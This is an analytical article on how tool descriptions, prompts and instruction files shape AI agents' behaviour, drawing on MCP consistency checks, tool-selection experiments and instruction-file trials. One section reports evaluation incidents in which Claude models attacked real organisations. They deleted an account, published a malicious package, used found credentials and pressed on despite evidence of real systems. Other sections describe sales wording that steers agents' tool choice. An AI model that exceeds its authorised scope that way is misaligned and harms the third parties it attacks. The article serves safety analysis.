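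Of the 19,200 tools in the collection, 17,030 had a description to check, and DCIChecker reported 1,907 of those (11.2%) as inconsistent. The inconsistent tools were found in 775 of the 2,214 servers (35%).

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that many descriptions mention features the developer intended to add but never did. Undisclosed side effects made up about a quarter of cases. One tool was described as a simple echo, which repeats a message back, but it also returned a secret key from the server's settings.

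Only 183 servers had three or more inconsistent tools, but they account for 60% of all cases. In servers with several faults, about two thirds of the faulty tools shared the most common subtype on their server. Shared templates and habits would explain this. If so, after a reviewer finds one overclaim, the same author's other tools are a good place to look next.

Shi and colleagues also ran existing scanners on the 197 inconsistent tools from their labelled set. Semgrep, which searches code for patterns, flagged five, and Bandit, which looks for common security problems in Python, flagged 34. These low numbers are expected, because both scanners were built to find insecure code. Among the artificial examples, Bandit flagged 31 of the 40 tools that leak data, presumably because the leaks involve calls that its rules classify as risky. These detections are partly coincidence, since Bandit would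 have given the same warnings if the descriptions had disclosed the leaks. Shi and colleagues also rebuilt MCPDiff, an earlier method that does compare descriptions with code, from its published account, and their version found 90 of the 197.

### The reported recall of 97%

DCIChecker caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the labelled sample, a recall of 97%, but this figure doesn't apply to the whole collection. For the sample, Shi and colleagues randomly drew 200 tools that DCIChecker had reported as inconsistent and 200 that it had passed. In the full collection, it passed almost eight tools for every one it reported. Its misses are all among the tools it passed, so an evenly split sample makes them look much rarer than they are.

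The published numbers allow a correction. Of the 200 reported tools, 192 really were inconsistent, or 96%. Of the 200 passed tools, five were inconsistent after all, or 2.5%. In the full collection DCIChecker reported 1,907 tools and passed 15,123, which gives

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{0.96 \times 1907}{0.96 \times 1907 + 0.025 \times 15123} \approx \frac{1831}{1831 + 378} \approx 83\%$$

The estimate is rough because it depends on only five misses. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate among passed tools is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which corresponds to recall of 94% to 68%. The central estimate raises the number of inconsistent tools from 1,907 to about 2,200, or 13% of those with a description.

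The same correction lowers the estimated precision much more for the prompt that looks only for inconsistencies. The published totals imply that it flagged 50 of the 200 tools that DCIChecker passed, 45 of them wrongly. Applied to the whole collection, it would flag about 5,700 tools, roughly three in five of them wrongly. A developer who only asks a model "What is wrong with this description?" can expect similar results.

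The sample also favours DCIChecker over the other scanners, because DCIChecker had already reported half of the tools in it. An inconsistent tool that only Bandit could detect was unlikely to be included. Shi and colleagues don't report whether the labellers knew DCIChecker's results. If the labellers knew, this may have biased their labels towards those results.

### A false sentence about the network

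A system prompt often contains statements about the agent's environment, such as today's date or the folders it may use. Nobody can check these statements by reading a tool's code.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. All four happened in exercises built by a company called Irregular. In these "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt in each case stated that the model had no internet access, although it did.

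Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with nearly the same name. It attacked that company's website in four runs and deleted a user's account in one of them. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working, and it went on to gain administrator access to a stranger's machine.

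Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, and neither company knew about it until the review in July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise describes the access as unintentional.

Such an error can go unnoticed. The sentence describes a setting on a network, in this case one that another company had built. Type checkers ignore what a prompt means, and a network tool examines the settings without the prompt. DCIChecker wouldn't help either, because its bundle contains a tool's code but not the firewall rules of the machine where the code runs. A false sentence of this kind also doesn't cause an error message. A program stops if a file it needs is missing, but no part of the harness needed internet access to be blocked to run.

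The agents' behaviour also rarely showed that the sentence was false. Irregular counted such incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a tester could have watched thousands of runs without seeing one.

### How much the false sentence explains

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their disposition to behave as their developers intend). The prompts had misinformed the models, which then treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and it identifies biased reasoning about the evidence and reckless persistence with the task as further causes.

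Mythos 5 judged 79% of the outputs it had received during the incident to be signs of a real system when it was shown them one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. During the incident, it had clearly described its evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also restarted the model from points in the middle of the transcript, with the evidence altered. When they restarted it just before it committed to publishing the package and gave it stronger signs of a real network, it wrote that the target might be real more often, up from about 11% to 88% of runs, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of the runs.

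Opus 4.7 is a different case because it wrote during the incident that the company was real, so the false sentence is unlikely to have persuaded it otherwise. It still treated the company as part of the exercise. None of the four prompts stated which systems were off limits, and that omission may have mattered more in this case than the false sentence. When the researchers restarted Opus 4.7 and added a banner forbidding access, the share of runs in which it acted against the site fell from about 69% to 23%. A firm note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

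These experiments show that the false sentence doesn't fully explain what the models did, but they don't show that it was harmless. The restarted models had already read it, and Anthropic doesn't describe a run that tested its influence directly by correcting it at the start and changing nothing else.

Another incident suggests that a model can behave this way without being misled about the network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations.

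All of this is a developer's analysis of its own models, but Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

### Keeping the text true

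The most reliable way to keep a statement in step with the code is to write the fact once and generate the sentence from it. In the stock tool, one list could supply both the description and the check:

```python
PERIODS = ["1d", "5d", "1mo", "3mo", "6mo", "1y",
           "2y", "5y", "10y", "ytd", "max"]

@mcp.tool(description="Get historical stock prices. "
          f"Valid periods: {', '.join(PERIODS)}.")
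def get_historical_stock_prices(
    ticker: str, period: str = "1mo"
) -> str:
    if period not in PERIODS:
        raise ValueError("Unknown period")
    return download_prices(ticker, period)
```

If a programmer removes `10y` from the list, it disappears from the description too. The text has to go in the `description` argument because Python doesn't accept an f-string as a docstring and would leave the function without one.

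This works only for facts that the code already contains in a usable form. The advice to use one tool for recent prices and another for company news is not in any list in the program. A language model could write that advice from the code, but someone would then have to check it.

Generating a sentence from a configuration file can also fail, because the file may be wrong. In the 2026 incidents, a sentence generated from the intended network settings would have been just as false as the one in the prompt. The harness needs to test the network itself:

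```python
exposed = [m for m in machines if can_reach_internet(m)]
if exposed:
    raise RuntimeError(f"Internet open from: {exposed}")
```

Here `can_reach_internet` stands for code that tries to contact an outside address from a given machine. The test has to cover every machine the agent might get into, not only the one where it starts. The internal research model reached the internet through its targets, so a test from its own machine might have found nothing. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the exercise, which a simple connection test could also miss. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic therefore asks its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation and to have the model under test try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection.

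The same guidance recommends that prompts state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction can't become false when someone misconfigures a firewall, but it works only if the model follows it. In one of the September experiments, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope near the points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder.

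Shi and colleagues recommend that developers maintain tool descriptions together with the code, claim only what they have implemented, and disclose side effects. They also want the operators of MCP tool directories to ask for evidence that descriptions are accurate, at least for tools that can do serious damage.

A project could run a checker like DCIChecker whenever any function in a tool's bundle changes, because an edit to a helper function can make a description in another, unchanged file false. False alarms should be tolerable, since on the corrected figures DCIChecker wrongly flags about one in 200 accurately described tools. But it misses about one in six inconsistent tools, so a pass is weak evidence that a description is accurate. If a tool can spend money or delete data, a person should still compare its description with its code.

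Statements about the outside world need checking even when nobody edits anything. Irregular searched for real companies with the same name as its fictional one but missed a little-known website. A search that finds nothing can also go out of date, because anyone can register a domain later. Irregular now plans to recheck the names in its exercises before each run and to work with its customers to write down each exercise's assumptions.

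## How much wording changes what agents do

A sentence of empty praise in a tool's description can lead an agent to choose that tool for most of its calls, while an accurate statement about the code may have no effect. Measuring the effect of a particular wording requires experiments that run the same agent with and without it.

Wording can change which tool the agent chooses, which arguments it passes, whether the task succeeds and what the run costs. One of these often changes without the others. If two tools fetch the same share prices, a sentence that shifts every call from one to the other doesn't change the user's answer. Published figures for the effect of descriptions range from less than one percentage point to a twelvefold difference, partly because they measure different things.

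### Which tool the agent chooses

The largest effects appear when several tools could do the same job. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 test questions that each came with one suitable tool. They offered the model two copies of that tool, edited the description of one copy, and ran every question with the copies listed in both orders.

One edit added a sentence to a function's description claiming that the function was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then called the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the unedited copy in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was nearly eight to one. Combining several edits, including a usage example and a claim that the function was actively maintained, raised GPT-4.1's ratio to twelve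 to one.

A tool's position in the list mattered about as much as the wording of its description. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. A comparison that always lists the tool with the revised description first could therefore show a large advantage even if the revision had no effect.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) ran a similar contest on two small OpenAI models newer than GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, after fixing the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. The models had to call exactly one of two tools. A single superlative, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of the calls by 31 percentage points on nano and 39 on mini. Four kinds of praise together raised it by 44 and 43 points. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of the forecast grid,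 raised the share about as much as one superlative.

These effects are about as large as the earlier ones. In Faghih and colleagues' data, the bare claim that a tool was the most effective function raised GPT-4.1's correct use of it by about 33 points above the average for two identical copies. The gap between first and second place was 67 points in the earlier data and 72 points on both newer models. The two experiments differ in detail, but their results give no sign that OpenAI's small models have become harder to sway.

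Models from different companies can respond differently to the same wording. In Haochuan Wang's exploratory experiments with five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the tool with a sales-heavy description in 68% of trials, while the other four chose it in 81% to 95%. The sales-heavy descriptions were also longer and hinted at extra capabilities, so praise may not explain the whole effect. Claude barely responded to any single kind of praise. When both descriptions were neutral, it picked the first tool in only 21% of trials.

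Sales language is an extreme case, and most descriptions differ in duller ways. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested ordinary differences on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The competing tools could all do the job and differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. To separate the effect of the difference from that of position, they modelled the choice as

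$$\Pr(\text{tool } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has the variant under test and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of that variant, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. On Claude, for example, a description that explained the parameters of a tool for filing software issues had a $\beta$ of 1.72, which multiplies the tool's odds of being chosen over a rival by about 5.6. With three tools available, 21 of the 30 estimates for descriptions differed clearly from zero, and all 21 favoured the fuller description.

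Differences in the parameters usually had a larger effect than differences in the description. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's `to` parameter to `recipient_id`, the tool's share of calls fell to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. With the name `receiver`, its share was 35% to 51%. The drop probably occurred because `recipient_id` suggests an account number, while the user has supplied an email address. Adding the same explanatory note to the field in both tools eliminated the drop. A type checker won't flag a parameter that has been renamed consistently, but the change could stop agents from using the tool almost entirely.

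These preferences matter most when the request gives no reason to choose one tool over another. When the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Without such a request, they picked the first tool in 81% to 100% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so too, although it favoured the second tool in Haochuan Wang's trials, so the direction of the bias can depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or down to its minimum, and models that reason before calling a tool might choose differently.

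Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and rewrote the description of one server in each group to meet their own quality standard. Over 1,000 queries, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, with a range from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The 20% baseline assumes an even split among the five servers. They didn't test the five original descriptions against one another, and they don't mention rotating the order in which the servers were listed. Some of the 72% could therefore come from the rewritten server's position in the list, or from an advantage it had before the rewrite.

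In a second experiment on the same model, they varied one quality of the description at a time for ten servers:

| Quality of the description | Selected when good | Selected when poor | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (what the tool does and when to use it) | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

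For very short requests such as "Read file", the effect of functionality rose to 14.2 points, presumably because the model had little other information. The result for accuracy is harder to interpret because the model never receives the code, so it can't tell an accurate description from an equally plausible false one. It must have responded to something else about the accurate descriptions, perhaps their more precise account of the parameters, in which case an equally precise false description might have done just as well.

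### Which arguments it passes

Praise in a tool's description has little effect on how well a model fills in the tool's arguments. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 called at least one of the two copies of a tool correctly in 81.0% of cases when the descriptions were identical and in 78.9% when one of them had the winning sentence of praise, even though the sentence drew most of the calls to that copy.

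Information about what input a tool expects is more likely to help. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that returns the year a scientific work was published. Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent passed "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, which isn't the title of any work. When the description asked for the full title, the agent passed *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and got the year. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web search queries, which biased the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description.

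In both cases the call was valid and the tool ran, so counting rejected calls would have missed the problem. But these are single examples, and large-scale measurements of arguments alone are hard to find. Benchmarks usually count a step as successful only if the agent picks the right tool and the call works, which combines the two effects.

### Whether the task succeeds

If the competing tools are equally good, the choice between them doesn't affect the result. Haochuan Wang also tested pairs in which one tool couldn't do the job. When the weaker tool covered the wrong region or language, neither OpenAI model ever chose it, with or without praise. When its fault was a number that was too small, such as a limit of 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, praise did real damage. These are the shares of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool, over four kinds of task with numeric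 limits:

| How the limits appeared | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| In prose | 84% | 49% |
| As separate labelled fields | 88% | 75% |

The hardest case involved a 300 MB file and two tools, one limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of the trials without praise and 80% of the trials with it. The limit was stated each time, so a reviewer would have found both descriptions accurate and complete.

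Hasan and colleagues, who studied whole tasks, first rated tool descriptions on six components: purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, explanation of parameters, examples, and length and completeness. Three language models scored each component from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a description smell, a recurring weakness such as an unclear purpose. Of 856 tools on 103 servers, 97.1% had at least one smell. About 90% failed on limitations, nearly as many on guidelines, 84% on parameters and 56% on purpose. The entire description of one PayPal tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Companies' official servers did no better than those run by volunteers. Wang and colleagues, who applied a different standard to 10,831 servers, also found widespread faults, including 7,894 cases of repeated tool names and 3,449 of parameters with the wrong meaning.

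Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions of the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks that uses scripts to check the results. The median scores for the six components rose from between 1 and 2 to nearly 5. The agents improved much less:

| Model | Tasks solved, original text | Tasks solved, rewritten text | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
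|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain across the four models is 5.85 percentage points. For the first three, the results with the original descriptions come from the benchmark's own publication, because rerunning everything would have cost too much. Their gains may therefore also reflect differences between the two teams' set-ups. Hasan and colleagues ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, which solved 36 tasks with the original descriptions and 49 with the new ones, a gain that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.02). Its context window was too small for the full rewrite, so its new descriptions included only the purpose, guidelines and limitations.

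The paper also reports that performance got worse in 16.67% of cases, or four of the 24 combinations of model and subject area. The percentages imply that three of these declines, all on Qwen3-Coder, were of one task each, which an agent could lose by bad luck. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 went from solving 15 web search tasks to solving 10, but Hasan and colleagues had also switched to a different search service for that area. Rewriting may well hurt sometimes, but these four cases are weak evidence for it. The evidence that rewriting helps is firmer in finance, where all four models improved by 15 to 32.5 points.

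To find out which parts of the new text mattered, Hasan and colleagues carried out an ablation, which means removing parts and measuring what changes. They did this for five combinations of model and subject, including two in which the full rewrite had done worse than the original. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Text in the descriptions | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
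|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| Full rewrite | 57.5 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| Full rewrite without examples | 55.0 | 26.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

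No combination of components is best everywhere. In finance, purpose and guidelines alone beat the full text. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to practical hints in the guidelines, such as setting a price tool's end date one day later than expected, and to a confusing remark that the rewriting model had put under limitations. That is plausible, but the gap is only four tasks out of 40, and they identified the best combination after seeing all the results. Across the five columns, agents solved 15 tasks with the best short version that they missed with the full rewrite, and 11 the other way round. These differences are too small to rank the components, but the ablation does suggest that much of the added text was unnecessary.

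### What the extra words cost

The reported 67.46% rise in steps is again a median over four models. Three of them took between 54% and 102% more steps than in the benchmark's published runs. Qwen3-Next, the only model with a baseline from the same team, averaged 26% fewer steps than that baseline. Yet Hasan and colleagues report that about three quarters of its tasks took more steps. Both results can hold only if a minority of long runs became much shorter. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, and part of it may come from the change in set-up.

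Richer descriptions can lead an agent to do more work. In one navigation task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps with the richer descriptions instead of 9, and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8. The benchmark counted both runs as failures because it requires all 11. A user might have found the longer run's answer more useful, or might have objected to paying for about twice as many steps.

When a rewrite lengthens the tool definitions, the cost also rises faster than the number of steps, because the harness resends the definitions at every step. If their length doubles and the agent takes two thirds more steps, the model reads more than three times as much descriptive text. Hasan and colleagues put the price of one benchmark run at $75 to $600, depending on the provider. This expense also discourages developers from measuring the effect of their own edits.

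### When a model writes the descriptions

Several teams have automated the rewriting of tool descriptions. Guo and colleagues trained a model to do this on 991 tools and tested it on 4,585 others. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on queries that needed several tools rose from 33.5% with the original descriptions to 44.6%. An ordinary prompt asking a model to improve each description reached 41.5%, and did slightly better than the trained rewriter on single-step queries. The test harness ran the correct tool at every step, whatever the agent had chosen, so that one mistake couldn't affect later steps. This isolates the effect of the descriptions, but agents in real use don't have their mistakes corrected this way.

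The gain was at most 1.4 points on Gemini-3-pro-preview, a stronger model. Guo and colleagues measured it on a different benchmark, so it's unclear whether the model needed less help or the benchmark left less room for improvement. They also tried EasyTool, an older rewriting method designed for early models such as the original ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 performed worse with EasyTool's descriptions than with the originals, so advice on wording evidently goes out of date.

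*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest effects. It studied a working product, a Microsoft group-chat agent that routes each request to one or more of nine skills, such as email or calendar. With descriptions that people had tuned by hand, the agent's F1 score for routing, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned requests, was 79.4%. Replacing one skill's description with a version that a model had revised after seeing the routing errors gave an average of 79.2%. Replacing it with one that a model wrote from little more than the skill's name gave 78.4%. Changing only one description out of nine dilutes the effect, but an agent with a few distinct skills does seem to tolerate a lot of variation in wording.

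Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting descriptions with feedback on errors improved the score by about 4.5 points when an agent had to search a catalogue of about 16,000 tools, but by less than one point when it chose from a short fixed list. Rewriting without feedback raised the score by 1.5 to 2.1 points with the large catalogue and lowered it by 0.8 to 1.4 points with the short list. The practical benefit was saving time, since in the one case they timed, a person took two hours to tune a skill's description and the automated process took less than four minutes.

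Anthropic reports that Claude-optimised tools for Slack and Asana, a project-management service, outperformed the versions its researchers had written. It compared them on tasks kept out of the optimisation, which guards against tuning the tools to the test. But Claude revised the tools' code as well as their descriptions, so the gain can't be credited to wording alone.

Automatic rewriting may add unverified claims to a tool description. Guo and colleagues' rewriter works without running the tool. For a service that rates how walkable an address is, it added that two options accept only the exact text "1" and that the tool is unsuitable for real-time traffic data. It inferred these rules from the parameter list and from patterns it had learned on other tools. If such a guess is wrong, the new description is clearer than the old one but less accurate, and the benchmark will show the error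 only if a test query depends on that rule.

### Ratings by models and measured effects

These studies rely heavily on models, and a sceptic could object that the models are evaluating their own output. In Hasan and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini was one of three models that scored the descriptions, and it also rewrote them using the jury's rubric. The near-perfect scores afterwards mostly show that a model can follow a rubric. The three models agreed well on five of the six components and moderately on examples, but their agreement doesn't establish that the rubric measures anything useful, and no people scored the descriptions for comparison. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model found the faults, and models generated the test descriptions and queries. If the model that chooses among tools also wrote one of the descriptions, it may favour its own style.

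Hasan and colleagues argue that models are suitable judges of descriptions because models are the intended readers. That is a fair reason to ask a model whether a description is clear to it, but only running the agent can show whether a clear description leads to better work.

The objection applies less to the measured effects on behaviour, because most of those figures don't rest on models' opinions as the 97.1% figure does. Faghih and colleagues and Li and colleagues recorded which tool the model called, which requires no judgement of quality. Guo and colleagues compared the calls with known correct tools and checked that they ran. A model wrote Li and colleagues' test requests, but people checked them, and every competing tool received the same ones.

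A tool description's rubric score is a weak guide to how the description affects agents. Almost every description failed the rubric. Repairing them all brought their scores close to the maximum, but success rose in only 13 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. The rubric requires examples, but removing them made no significant difference. The rubric gives no credit for praise, although in Haochuan Wang's trials a single superlative shifted about as many tool calls as a checkable fact.

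Hasan and colleagues improved all the descriptions at once, so their results can't show whether the tools with the worst scores had caused the failures. A smell count might still help a developer decide where to look first, but nobody has shown that it predicts which repair will matter.

### Wording and safety

Most of these experiments involve harmless tasks, and there is much less evidence on conduct that matters for safety. Haochuan Wang included pairs in which the praised tool requested access to personal data that the task didn't need. Praise increased the choice of that tool by at most 3 points. This is encouraging, but the user's request stated that no personal data was necessary. As with the `cc` field, an explicit requirement may have determined the choice, and the result doesn't show what the models would do if the user hadn't mentioned privacy.

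The same researcher tested two warnings on five models. When a line in the system prompt stated that some tools came from commercial partners, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the promoted tool less often, by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label on the tool itself reduced that choice by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. A specific label next to the tool seems to work better than a general caution further away, but the trials were exploratory and covered three subject areas chosen because sales language had worked well there.

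The notes and reminders in Anthropic's replays of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents had the largest effects on harmful conduct. The researchers inserted them in the middle of a run. A rule in a system prompt comes at the start, perhaps hundreds of turns before the harmful action, so the same words could have less effect there. None of these experiments measured how often an agent broke a standing safety rule before and after a one-word change, such as "should" to "must".

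## Why the same line works differently in different prompts and models

Because the effect of embedded text depends on the model's weights and the rest of the rendered context, no line has a fixed effect of its own. Ordinary code is easier to check in isolation, as with this function for turning a price into whole cents:

```python
def to_cents(amount: Decimal) -> int:
    return int(amount * 100)
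```

A type checker can confirm that `to_cents` returns a whole number without looking at any of the code that calls it. It then checks each caller against the function's signature alone, so a programmer who adds a tenth caller doesn't need to recheck the other nine. This guarantee covers only the type of the result, not whether the amount is correct, but it holds wherever the function is used.

For a line $\ell$ in a prompt, the closest equivalent is a difference between two probabilities:

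$$\Delta(\ell;\ c, \theta) = P(b \mid c + \ell;\ \theta) - P(b \mid c;\ \theta)$$

Here $b$ is some behaviour, such as asking the user a question before fetching a price, $c$ is the rest of the rendered context, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The difference can be large for one combination of $c$ and $\theta$, and zero or negative for another. Nobody can test every combination, because twenty optional instructions alone give $2^{20}$ possible prompts, over a million, without counting different orderings or user requests.

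### One sentence in another file

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the context in every session. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which this file was out of date. In one, the file prescribed `print` for progress messages, while all the existing code used `logging`. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, added a feature to each project.

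The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to a different file, which holds the user's personal instructions for all projects. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, although the outdated line's wording and place in the context had not changed.

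Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness delivering the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that commands hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. The results fit this explanation but test it only indirectly, because no run delivered the outdated line as tool output. In any case, someone who reviewed only the project's repository could not have predicted what the line would do, because the sentence that determined its effect was on the user's own machine.

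### Tools that interfere with one another

When a user connects another MCP server, its tool descriptions appear alongside the existing ones. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey, uses "tool-space interference" to describe how tools or agents that are reasonable on their own can make the whole system less effective when combined. The agent may take more steps, cost more, recover badly from errors or fail at the task.

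The survey's example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share a task, with one browsing the web and another using the command line. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server, the system has three ways to work with a GitHub project: the website, the `git` command and the new tools. Switching to another branch (a parallel version of the code) on the website doesn't switch it on the command line, and permission to use the new tools doesn't log the browser in. An agent that switches between these methods partway through a task can therefore be wrong about the state of its work, even if every tool description is accurate.

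Microsoft examined 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools whose names collided with those of tools on other servers. The most common name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers. If a user connects two of these, the harness can't determine which `search` the model is calling. OpenAI's agent kit raises an error in this situation, and Claude Code avoids it by adding a prefix to each name. A script can find identical names if it has a list of the servers the user will connect. It is less helpful with `web_search`, `search_web` and `google_search`, which differ but are still easy to confuse.

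Most of the servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, and each of the next ten had more than 100. OpenAI's limit at the time was 128 tools, and it recommended aiming for fewer than 20. Tool results can also take up much of the context. Half of the tools that ran successfully in the survey returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but one returned 557,766, more than GPT-5's context window could hold.

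These counts show how common the conditions for interference are, not how often it happens, because Microsoft didn't connect the servers to an agent in different combinations and count the failed tasks. The survey quotes a loss of up to 85% for some models with large sets of tools, but that figure comes from other research on models from 2025 or earlier, and Microsoft expected newer models to perform better.

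### Trials of repository instruction files

Instruction files are a good test of whether a text's effect carries over from one setting to another, because the same file accompanies many different tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less familiar ones. The agents worked with no instruction file, a model-generated one or, in the less familiar projects, the one the project's developers had written. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code 15 tasks and Codex 17, and ran each task three times per condition.

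Two other trials are more favourable to such files. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured how long Codex took and how much text it produced on 124 small changes, but did not check whether the changes were correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, gave Claude Code seven sets of rules, most of them from other people's projects, on 58 tasks that it had solved only some of the time.

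| Trial | Change in tasks solved (percentage points) | Change in cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | −0.5 in popular projects, −2 in the others | Cost up 20% and 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | +2.4 | Cost up by at most 19% |
| Khatri, Claude Code | +2.3 | No clear change overall |
| Khatri, Codex | −1.9 | No clear change |
| Lulla and colleagues, Codex | Not measured | Median time down 29%, median output down 17% |
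| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | +6.9 to +13.8 | Not compared |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant on its own, but the files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, Gloaguen and colleagues' agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost.

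The two trials found opposite effects on cost, although both used closely related OpenAI models. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines, and projects whose files described the code's structure and conventions. The result also depends on the measure, since Codex wrote less and finished sooner, but the median total of tokens it processed, including everything it read, rose by about 1%. The saving in money may therefore be much smaller than the saving in time.

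In Khatri's trial, a one-line warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes seems to have helped one agent and not the other. With the instruction file containing this warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, while Codex took about as long as before. Such a warning can save time only for an agent that would otherwise run the whole suite. But this comparison rests on five tasks, and the whole trial was so small that Khatri calculated only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect on success.

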